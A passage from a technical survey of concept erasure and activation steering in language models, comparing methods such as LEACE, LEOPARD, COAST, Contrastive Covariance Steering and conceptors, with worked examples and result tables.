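Description length summarises each learning curve, and is lower when a network learns more from less data. On normalised images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, QLEACE raised the description length from 7.14 to 11.41 for a feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2.

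A variant that applies the same map to every example cannot add such clues. It runs LEACE first, then projects out the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. Some quadratic information remains, and in most cases the networks learned faster than after LEACE alone, perhaps because removing the highest-variance directions made the images easier to learn from. Quirke and Belrose recommend caution with all the quadratic methods they tried. They trained their networks on edited images, so it is still unknown how often a probe trained on a language model's activations would find similar clues after QLEACE.

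### Density matching

LEOPARD, the method of Saillenfest and Lemberger, tries to make the classes' whole distributions equal instead of matching only their means and covariances. It measures the gap between two classes by the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from one class, y and y′ come from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) measures how close two points are. The discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the Gaussian classes with variances of 1 and 9 and σ = 1, it is 0.577 + 0.229 − 2 × 0.302 ≈ 0.20, although the means are equal.

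LEOPARD uses gradient descent to find an orthogonal projection that makes this discrepancy small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions, r. Once fitted, it needs no labels. But a projection can remove a difference in variance only by deleting the directions in which the variances differ. In the modified running example, only x₂ remains after the mean difference is removed, so LEOPARD would have to delete x₂ too. In high-dimensional activations, some dimensions survive, but LEOPARD may have to delete many.

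The table shows this drawback for gender in the BERT biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers that train a neural network to transform the activations. The LEOPARD rows use a version that removes the mean differences first, which works much better. At 150 dimensions, this step lowers gender accuracy from 82.1% to 55.9%.

| Edit | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
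|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

LEOPARD hides gender about as well as KRaM while keeping 14 points more accuracy on professions, but it removes 618 of 768 dimensions. It does less well on the tweets. With only 15 of 300 dimensions left, a probe still predicts dialect with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment with 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% after either FaRM or KRaM.

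Results like these depend on how hard one tries to recover the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the accuracy of the best one. On frozen BERT activations, probes could still predict gender 8 points above chance after the best of the earlier erasers they tested, which included FaRM and KRaM. Their own method, Obliviator, brought probe accuracy close to chance by training a series of encoders to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between activation and label.

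A more recent method of nonlinear erasure preserves more of the other information in the activations. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept. They also train a decoder to reconstruct the original activation from that output and the concept label, which forces the encoder to keep everything except the concept. With gender accuracy at about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% for this method, 56% for Obliviator and 61% for a version of Obliviator that also used profession labels. Simai and colleagues prove that the erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is truly independent of the concept. A trained network only approximates both conditions, so probes are still needed to test whether a particular network has erased the concept.

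### Probes within subgroups

When a concept is associated with a task, an edit can hide the concept across the whole population but leave it readable among examples with the same task label. He et al. call this conditional leakage. To test for it, one trains a probe that also receives the task label, then measures its AUROC separately for each task label.

The table gives AUROCs for their radiographs of collapsed lungs and chest tubes, using activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on radiographs. The first two rows use a logistic probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

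| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

The LEACE version would have passed a common audit, even though someone who already knows the diagnosis can still learn a good deal about the patient's treatment from the edited activation. The audit compares a probe on the edited activation with the diagnosis alone. The diagnosis predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and few patients without a tube do. The probe reaches only 0.804, but only about a fifth of the pairs behind that figure compare two patients with the same diagnosis. Within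 those pairs, the probe's AUROC is 0.771.

The same audit would also rank the two edits wrongly. Task-conditional LEACE looks worse in the first row only because it leaves in place information that the diagnosis already reveals.

Some of the linear leakage comes from estimation error, especially because very few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung. He et al. removed this error by fitting the edits on the same activations later given to the probe. A logistic probe given the diagnosis then had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The nonlinear leakage is much larger. On the face photographs, probes given the task label still averaged 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE.

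A better eraser of the usual kind wouldn't solve this problem. He and colleagues give an example in which the task label and the concept are independent coin flips, and the edited activation records only whether they match. On its own, the activation contains no information about the concept, so it passes every linear and nonlinear test over the whole population, but anyone who also knows the task label can use it to work out the concept exactly.

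### Probes at later layers

The next layers of a language model apply nonlinear functions to the edited activation. In the variance example, two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can undo linear erasure. One computes max(x₂, 0) and the other max(−x₂, 0), so their sum is |x₂|. The average of |x₂| is 0.80 in texts without the concept and 2.39 in texts with it, so the class means differ again. A linear probe one layer later has an AUROC of 0.795.

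Later attention heads can also copy the concept from earlier tokens if the edit changes only the last token's activation. Repeating the test with every token edited helps to show whether this happened. If the later probe now fails, the concept was coming from other positions. If it still works, the edited activations probably contained the concept in nonlinear form. Concept scrubbing addresses both problems by fitting a new LEACE edit at every layer, but each layer can still use the nonlinear information before the next edit.

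### What a change in behaviour shows

Amnesic probing erases a concept to test whether a model relies on it. A common shortcut is to project out only the weights of a trained probe. The researcher then concludes that the model relies on what the probe detected if performance falls, and that it doesn't if performance holds.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the shortcut usually leaves the concept in place. Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether the number of ones so far is odd. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. Accuracy also recovered after refitting when Jiang deleted all the directions used by a multiclass probe.

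A two-coordinate example shows how this happens. Suppose the activation stores the same label twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy ruins the model's performance if later layers read the first copy, but has no effect if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read the label perfectly from the second copy.

Covariance also complicates these tests, because probe weights tend to favour low-variance directions. Projecting out such a direction changes almost nothing, whatever the model uses. Jiang's probes favour these directions partly because they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%.

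Jiang's necessity check instead runs INLP until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. This time the Mamba model lost almost all its accuracy. In the two pretrained models Jiang highlights, the relative loss was 71% and 89%, versus less than 3% for the random subspaces.

Projecting out the differences between class means would also pass the linear refit test on the fitting data, and would delete far fewer directions than INLP. Deleting fewer directions matters because a large edit can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) erased grammatical properties from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Unedited BERT did so 94.1% of the time. The figure after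 each slash is for the same number of random projections.

| Erased property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP used 779 and 765 projections for the first two properties, while the other methods used 41 and 45. On both, it did less damage than random projections, so its large effect isn't evidence that BERT relies on those properties. Mean projection and LEACE remove the same differences between class means, but accuracy is 3 to 7 points lower after mean projection than after LEACE. That gap probably reflects how the edit moves the activations rather than what BERT has learned about grammar.

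Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the edited model. If the edit had removed only those labels, performance should recover. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only 87% after INLP, so INLP had destroyed other information. The 97% exceeds the original 94.1%, which suggests that perfect labels help the model in ways its own activations did not.

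The refit and the change in behaviour have to be read together:

| Refitted linear probe | Model's behaviour | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Changes | The model is sensitive to the deleted direction, but may not need the concept |
| Still works | Does not change | Nothing about whether the model needs the concept |
| At chance | Changes more than after matched random edits | The model used something the edit removed, either the concept or a correlated feature |
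| At chance | Does not change | The model does not need the linear form at this layer, but may use a nonlinear form or another copy |

Several recent results are harder to interpret without a refit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) projected a truth direction out of one layer and changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The direction therefore affects some answers, but it is unclear whether the model produced the other 81.9% without any information about truth. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deleted probe directions for capitulation, where a model abandons its answer, in three models. Deleting the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while deleting the one with 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that better probes find directions that matter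 more to behaviour. With only three models, it is also possible that deleting the two weaker directions left more of the information behind.

Even a careful necessity check applies to only one layer at a time, and choosing the layer where a probe works best can be a mistake. In every pretrained model Jiang tested, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so the model may already have used a concept before the layer where it is easiest to read.

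## Steering by adding a vector, and its side effects

The simplest way to steer a model is to add a vector to its activations:

x′ = x + a‖x‖v.

Here v is a direction of length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the activation and a is the strength. The user chooses v, a, the layer and the tokens to edit. Sadeghi and Becker edit one layer just under halfway through the model, from the last token of the prompt onwards. They scale the step by ‖x‖ because activation length at that layer varies between models, from about 10 in Llama to 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

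The standard choice for v is the mean difference. We could improve on it by using covariance to correct the direction, or to predict which steps will disturb the rest of the model's behaviour.

### How to measure side effects

The most general measure compares the model's predictions on unrelated text with and without steering. Sadeghi and Becker take a set N of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions:

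K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_steered(·|x)).

K is zero if steering changes none of these predictions. It detects any kind of change, but only in the prediction for the one token after each sentence. It can miss errors that build up over a long answer or appear only on the task itself.

Task accuracy shows whether a steered model can still do other tasks. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored steered models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, with 100 questions from each. Accuracy can barely change even when the style of the answers changes a lot.

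Fluency matters because strong steering often produces repetitive or incoherent text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) follows the *AXBENCH* benchmark in using a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 for fluency gets 0 overall. When 23 people rated 296 of the answers, their ratings put the five methods in the same order as the language model's.

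Steering can also change behaviours that researchers didn't think to test. To look for such changes, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored every answer on 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty. Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering along random directions.

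### Comparing directions at equal side effect

One direction can look better than another because the experimenter used a larger steering strength. For small steps, the intended effect grows in proportion to the strength, while K grows with its square. Suppose that one direction has an effect of 1 at K = 0.001 and another has an effect of 1.5 at K = 0.004. Halving the second direction's strength reduces its K to 0.001 and its effect to 0.75, so the first direction has the larger effect at equal K.

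Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by steering along each direction at six strengths and interpolating to find its effect at a fixed K, which they set between 0.001 and 0.003 nats for each model and concept. In some of their tests, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect a method achieves while fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. Either approach is fairer than comparing vectors at the same length, because steps of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

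### Why a good probe can steer badly

In the running example, the concept moves activations along (1, 0) and formality, the nuisance feature, moves them along (1, 1). The best probe combines the two:

(5, −4) = 9·(1, 0) − 4·(1, 1).

Adding this vector to an activation moves it nine units along the concept and four units backwards along formality. The negative component is useful in a filter, where it subtracts interference from the score, but in a steering vector it makes the text less formal. Moving an activation across the whole gap between the classes takes a step of (2, −8/9), which lowers formality by 0.44 standard deviations. The mean difference, (2, 0), makes the same change to the concept without changing formality.

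The two directions can be much further apart in a real model than in the example, where their cosine is 0.78. Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 between the mean difference and directions near the best probes. A step along one of these directions therefore has at least 79% of its squared length perpendicular to the mean difference.

The mean difference loses this advantage when the label correlates with something else. In the earlier variation where texts with the concept are also more formal, the mean difference becomes (4, 2) = 2·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1), and adding it raises formality by one standard deviation. The probe's adjusted direction, scaled to change the concept by the same amount, has a smaller side effect, lowering formality by a third of a standard deviation.

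### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research group, Nora Belrose gave a different reason to prefer the mean difference. We usually don't know how the later layers read a concept from the activations. Belrose showed that the mean difference is the best direction to add in the worst case over the possible ways they could read it.

Suppose the later layers use some linear score w·x + b that predicts the concept better than a constant guess, under a convex loss that rewards higher scores for positive examples and lower ones for negative examples. By convexity, the expected loss is at least as large as if every example received its class's average score. If w·Δμ were zero or negative, the positive class would have an average score no higher than the negative class's, and giving all examples the negative class's average would do at least as well.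 That would be a constant guess, so any score that beats constant guessing must have

w·Δμ > 0.

Adding Δμ therefore raises every such score. No other direction is guaranteed to do so. For any other direction v, there is a w with w·Δμ > 0 and w·v < 0. A small enough positive multiple of w, with a suitable constant, has a lower logistic loss than guessing, but adding v lowers its score.

In the running example, a model might read the concept with the weights (1, 2), a poor readout but better than chance (AUROC 0.587). Adding (2, 0) raises the readout's score by 2, while adding the best probe, (5, −4), lowers it by 3.

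The guarantee covers even very bad readouts, which a well-trained model may not use. It also covers only the intended concept, so it doesn't show that the mean difference has small side effects. A later EleutherAI post proves a similar worst-case result for erasing a concept.

### Between the best probe and the mean difference

Most earlier studies compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested the whole ridge family w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, including its large-λ limit, the mean difference, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

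For truthfulness, the measure was how much steering increased the log-likelihood of the true answer to a question relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the measure was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best λ for steering was larger than the best λ for probing. The best probes used λ near τ, while the strongest steering directions used λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best λ for steering never fell below 3τ when the permitted K was varied from a quarter of its original value to four times that value.

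The gain from an intermediate direction depended on whether the probe and the steering prompt used matching texts. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 plus the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matching texts. In the table, the figure before each slash comes from the original texts and the one after it from the matched texts. All effects are relative to the mean difference at the same K. For the last column, they chose the best λ on half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

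| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing, original texts | Best λ for steering, original texts | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
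| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

With the original texts, a good truthfulness probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no intermediate direction did clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference on the original texts. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The figure of 1.87 for Gemma is less impressive than it looks, because the chosen direction was compared with a weakened mean difference. Removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19.

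Steering still worked best with a larger λ than probing in all six matched comparisons, and in 59 of 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where adding the truthfulness mean difference did not move the model towards true answers. Steering by rotating activations towards each direction, instead of adding a vector, also worked best with a larger λ than probing in the four cases where rotation could reach the required K.

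A simple model, in which only a step's component along Δμ changes the behaviour, explains much of this pattern. Under this model, the effect of w_λ relative to the mean difference is the cosine between w_λ and Δμ, multiplied by how many times larger a step along w_λ can be at the same K. Near the best probes, the cosine was at most 0.46, but the step could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for the best sentiment directions and for most directions in Gemma, so other components of the step sometimes help too.

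The difference between probing and steering was smaller for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a trivia question. At equal K, steering with the mean difference raised the abstention rate on uncertain errors by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while steering with the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. As a side effect, the mean difference also raised the abstention rate on questions the models had answered correctly, by 7, 3 and 1 points.

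Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while a transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fit the concept texts less well than neutral text.

All the steering results for truthfulness and sentiment measure changes in likelihood. The margin for the true answer can grow without changing which answer the model gives.

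### Two opposite ways to use covariance as a cost

One could also use the covariance to estimate a step's side effects in advance. The two obvious ways to do this often give opposite directions.

One penalty on a steering vector v is its squared Mahalanobis length, vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which is large when v points in a direction where activations vary little. The later layers were trained on typical activations, so a step outside the usual range might make the model behave unpredictably. The other penalty, vᵀΣv, is large when v points in a direction where activations vary a lot. Many other features may depend on such a direction, so a step along it could change all of them.

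The table compares three steps that move the first coordinate of the running example by 2, using the within-class covariance.

| Step | Rarity cost, vᵀΣ⁻¹v | Usage cost, vᵀΣv |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.6) | 0.80 | 58.4 |
| (2, 0), the mean difference | 2.22 | 20 |
| (2, −1.6), along the best probe | 6.49 | 7.2 |

The two penalties rank the steps in opposite orders. The rarity penalty is smaller when the second coordinate rises along with the first, as it normally does with formality. Lowering the second coordinate instead reduces the usage penalty, because it keeps the step away from the long axis of the ellipses.

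The best direction also depends on which score the step is meant to change. If the step must change a score w·x by a fixed amount, the direction Σw minimizes the rarity penalty and Σ⁻¹w minimizes the usage penalty. When w is the mean difference Δμ, minimizing the usage penalty gives the covariance-adjusted direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ. When w is the best probe, Σ⁻¹Δμ, minimizing the rarity penalty gives the mean difference, because Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel. Someone can therefore defend either direction as the least disruptive by choosing a suitable penalty and score.

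Which step disturbs formality less depends on how the later layers read formality from the activations. If they add the two coordinates, the mean difference changes formality by 2 and the step (2, −1.6) changes it by only 0.4. If they read only the second coordinate, the mean difference doesn't change formality and the step (2, −1.6) changes it by −1.6. The covariance of the activations doesn't describe the later layers, so we can't use it to tell which step disturbs formality less.

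### COAST: avoiding heavily used directions

Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST (collateral-damage minimizing activation steering), penalizes a steering step v according to how much it changes the model's readings of other features. If the model reads a feature as f·x, the step changes that reading by f·v, and the average squared change over all such features is vᵀE[ffᵀ]v. Nobody has a full list of the features, so COAST replaces E[ffᵀ] with the second-moment matrix of activations from 100,000 tokens of general web text. This substitution assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, so a direction that carries many strong features should have a large second moment. COAST doesn't subtract the mean, so it also penalizes moving along the average activation.

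COAST rescales each activation to length 1, then finds the new activation of length 1 with the lowest penalty among those that have a chosen cosine with the mean difference. The size and direction of the step therefore depend on the activation. If the penalty were the same in every direction, the solution would be Slerp, which rotates the activation straight towards the mean difference. Slerp also minimizes the worst possible change to any feature orthogonal to the mean difference.

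Nguyen and colleagues found correlations below −0.9 between the usage cost and accuracy on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. But they obtained the data points for these correlations by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering raises almost any measure of distance and usually lowers accuracy, so the rarity cost or plain squared length might correlate with accuracy just as strongly.

COAST also had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain vector addition at the same steering success. Most of that advantage may have nothing to do with covariance, because COAST also preserves the length of activations and pushes less on tokens that have little to do with the concept. Slerp does both too, so comparing it with COAST isolates the effect of the cost matrix. The table gives averages over a range of steering strengths, where success means changing the model's refusal behaviour as intended.

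| Model | Success, Slerp / COAST (%) | Accuracy, Slerp / COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 / 54.76 | 60.10 / 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 / 52.13 | 65.95 / 65.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 / 6.93 | 71.41 / 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 / 19.48 | 71.88 / 72.17 |

The differences are small and don't all favour COAST. It beat Slerp on the mathematics questions in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but there were only 100 questions. The experiment may understate what the cost matrix can do. COAST starts from Slerp's answer and improves it by gradient descent, but Nguyen and colleagues took only one step. They report that this was enough for strong performance, but a full optimisation would test the usage cost better.

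### Contrastive Covariance Steering: removing shared variation

Xenos and colleagues use covariance to clean the steering vector itself. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs texts for the target concept and for several other classes. It has four steps:

1. Average the class means to get a grand mean, and subtract it from the target class's mean. Call the result δ_t.
2. For every class c, compute the scatter around the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.
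3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter, and keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Project δ_t onto those eigenvectors and use the result as the steering vector.

The projection keeps the parts of δ_t that lie in directions where the target class varies more than the others do. It discards parts that also vary in the other classes, such as topic or writing style. If all classes have the same within-class covariance and r is 1, that covariance cancels, and only the positions of the class means matter. The running example has two classes with equal covariance, so with r equal to 1 the subtraction leaves a matrix of zeros and the method cannot choose a direction. The method needs either classes with different covariances or more than two classes.

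Xenos and colleagues tested whether CCS removes an unwanted feature by planting one in the training data. They sorted the training texts for ten concepts into five topics and built a skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Steering with δ_t alone scored 0.565 on the 0–2 scale with balanced topics and 0.306 with skewed ones. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the balanced data. The cosine between the steering vector and the planted topic direction was 0.849 for δ_t and 0.071 for CCS.

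This result supports avoiding directions along which other texts vary, which is also how to keep the usage cost low. But the training data had contaminated the steering vector, so the test doesn't compare the side effects of different steps towards the same clean concept. Deleting the known topic direction, which requires no covariance, worked even better, with a score of 0.583. Balancing the topics in the training data, where possible, would prevent the contamination.

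CCS also did well on ordinary data, beating six other activation methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of concepts. On *AXBENCH* it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the mean difference. Projecting the plain mean difference onto the CCS subspace accounted for a gain of 0.28 to 0.36 points. Describing the concept in the prompt still worked best, with scores of 0.97 to 1.05.

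These figures come from tuning k and r separately for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS beat the other activation methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. The comparison doesn't include Σ_W⁻¹Δμ or the intermediate directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested, so it doesn't show whether CCS uses covariance better than a simple ridge would.

In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B throughout 20-turn conversations. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference. Single-turn tests can therefore miss much of the damage from steering.

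### Sensitivity and sharp directions

Sadeghi and Becker's steering strengths provide some indirect evidence about the two costs. At equal K, the strength could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large near the best probes as along the mean difference. Since K grows with the square of the strength, a step of the same length caused about 45–60% as much divergence near the probes. Reducing λ always moves w_λ towards directions of lower within-class variance, where the rarity cost predicts more disturbance and the usage cost predicts less. The measurements match the usage cost's prediction, but they cover only one family of directions at a middle layer.

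Whether results agree with the usage cost can differ between layers. In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim's results at layer 6 agree with it, but Quemy's at the final layer contradict it, so a cost based on variance alone can't match both.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured sensitivity from the model itself. They chose a first token that would indicate the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and used its negative log probability as a loss. They then computed the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The directions with the largest second derivatives are sharp, meaning that a small change in the vector can change the output a lot. The main term in this matrix has the same form as the sensitivity matrix G, which approximates how much a small step changes the model's predictions.

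The 15 sharpest directions barely aligned with the 15 directions of highest variance. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what one would expect from random subspaces. One could not have reliably found the sharp directions using either the usage cost or the rarity cost.

Azizi and colleagues projected the sharp directions out of the mean difference. This removed 1–5% of its squared length, but the edited vector did better than the original in all 25 settings where they generated full answers, across three models and three behaviours. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 2.6% of the squared length reduced the divergence from the unsteered model's predictions by a factor of three to four.

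That divergence had been about 19 nats, thousands of times what Sadeghi and Becker allowed on neutral text. The original and edited vectors had nearly the same length but very different side effects, so scaling down the original might have recovered some of the gain. Repeating the comparison at equal K and at a strength someone might use in practice would be useful.

Azizi and colleagues also steered along the sharp part alone, which pushed the first token away from the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs. Random directions did the same on 60–86% of inputs in most settings, so the lower results for the sharp part aren't remarkable.

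### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of computing. For each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers to measure how steering towards each behaviour changed the 67 behaviours they scored. Their steering vectors were mean differences.

One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in side effects. Models became either more elaborate, with more initiative and longer explanations, or more terse. Many effects were one-way, so steering towards one trait changed another but not the reverse. Among the pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

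This asymmetry limits a common check, the cosine between two steering vectors. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it must predict the same sign for both effects. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. For newly steered behaviours, whitening the vectors before taking the cosine raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.145 to 0.244 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.135 to 0.274 in Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it from 0.282 to 0.248 in Qwen.

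The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It represents the first by its steering vector v and the second by the weights r of a linear probe a few layers later. A linear map W, fitted by ridge regression on ordinary text, predicts how activations at the first layer carry over to the second. The forecast is

r·Wv.

This method pairs a displacement with a probe, so it avoids the coordinate problem of comparing two displacements by their cosine. Covariance enters through W, which ridge regression computes by multiplying the covariance between the two layers by the regularised inverse of the first layer's covariance. The method needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model.

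Its rank correlations for newly steered behaviours were 0.354, 0.393 and 0.352 in the three models. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size, since ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under any steering identified the largest side effects more accurately.

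Ong and colleagues also replaced Wv with the change in activations they measured after steering the model. This improved the forecasts modestly at best, so most of the remaining error came from the probes.

Developers can use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but the forecasts do not replace the tests. The usual safety shortcut, checking that a steering vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction, did not work, because that cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals.

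## Steering with matrices: conceptors and affine maps

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it shifts a cloud of activations without changing the cloud's shape. An affine map,

x′ = Ax + b,

moves x by (A − I)x + b, which depends on x. It takes the mean of the cloud from μ to Aμ + b and the covariance from Σ to AΣAᵀ. One can therefore use it to push some activations harder than others, or to shrink some directions and leave the rest alone. The drawback is that A has d² entries, about 16.8 million when d is 4,096, while a vector has only d.

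### What a conceptor keeps

Herbert Jaeger described conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014), long before anyone steered language models with them. A conceptor is a matrix C that reproduces a set of activations as well as possible while staying small. It minimises

E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, and the aperture α sets how much their size matters. With R = E[xxᵀ], the second-moment matrix, this objective equals

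tr(R) − 2tr(CR) + tr(CRCᵀ) + α⁻²tr(CCᵀ).

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives CR + α⁻²C = R, so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C has the same eigenvectors as R. Along an eigenvector with second moment r, C keeps a share r/(r + α⁻²) of the activation. The table shows this share for second moments of 9 and 1, the within-class variances along the two diagonals of the running example.

| Aperture α | Share kept along (1, 1) | Share kept along (1, −1) |
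|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

At α = 1, the conceptor maps (3, 3) to (2.7, 2.7) and (3, −3) to (1.5, −1.5). It gives more weight to high-variance directions, whereas Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to low-variance ones.

The same aperture α can act very differently in different models because α⁻² has the units of a variance. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) used α = 0.05 for seven character traits in three models. The largest share that any conceptor kept was 0.17 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 0.002 in Llama-3.1-8B. Expressing α⁻² as a multiple of the average variance, as Sadeghi and Becker do with the ridge parameter λ, would make settings easier to compare across models.

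### AND, OR and NOT

Conceptors can be combined with three operations:

- NOT C = I − C
- C₁ OR C₂ = the conceptor of R₁ + R₂
- C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

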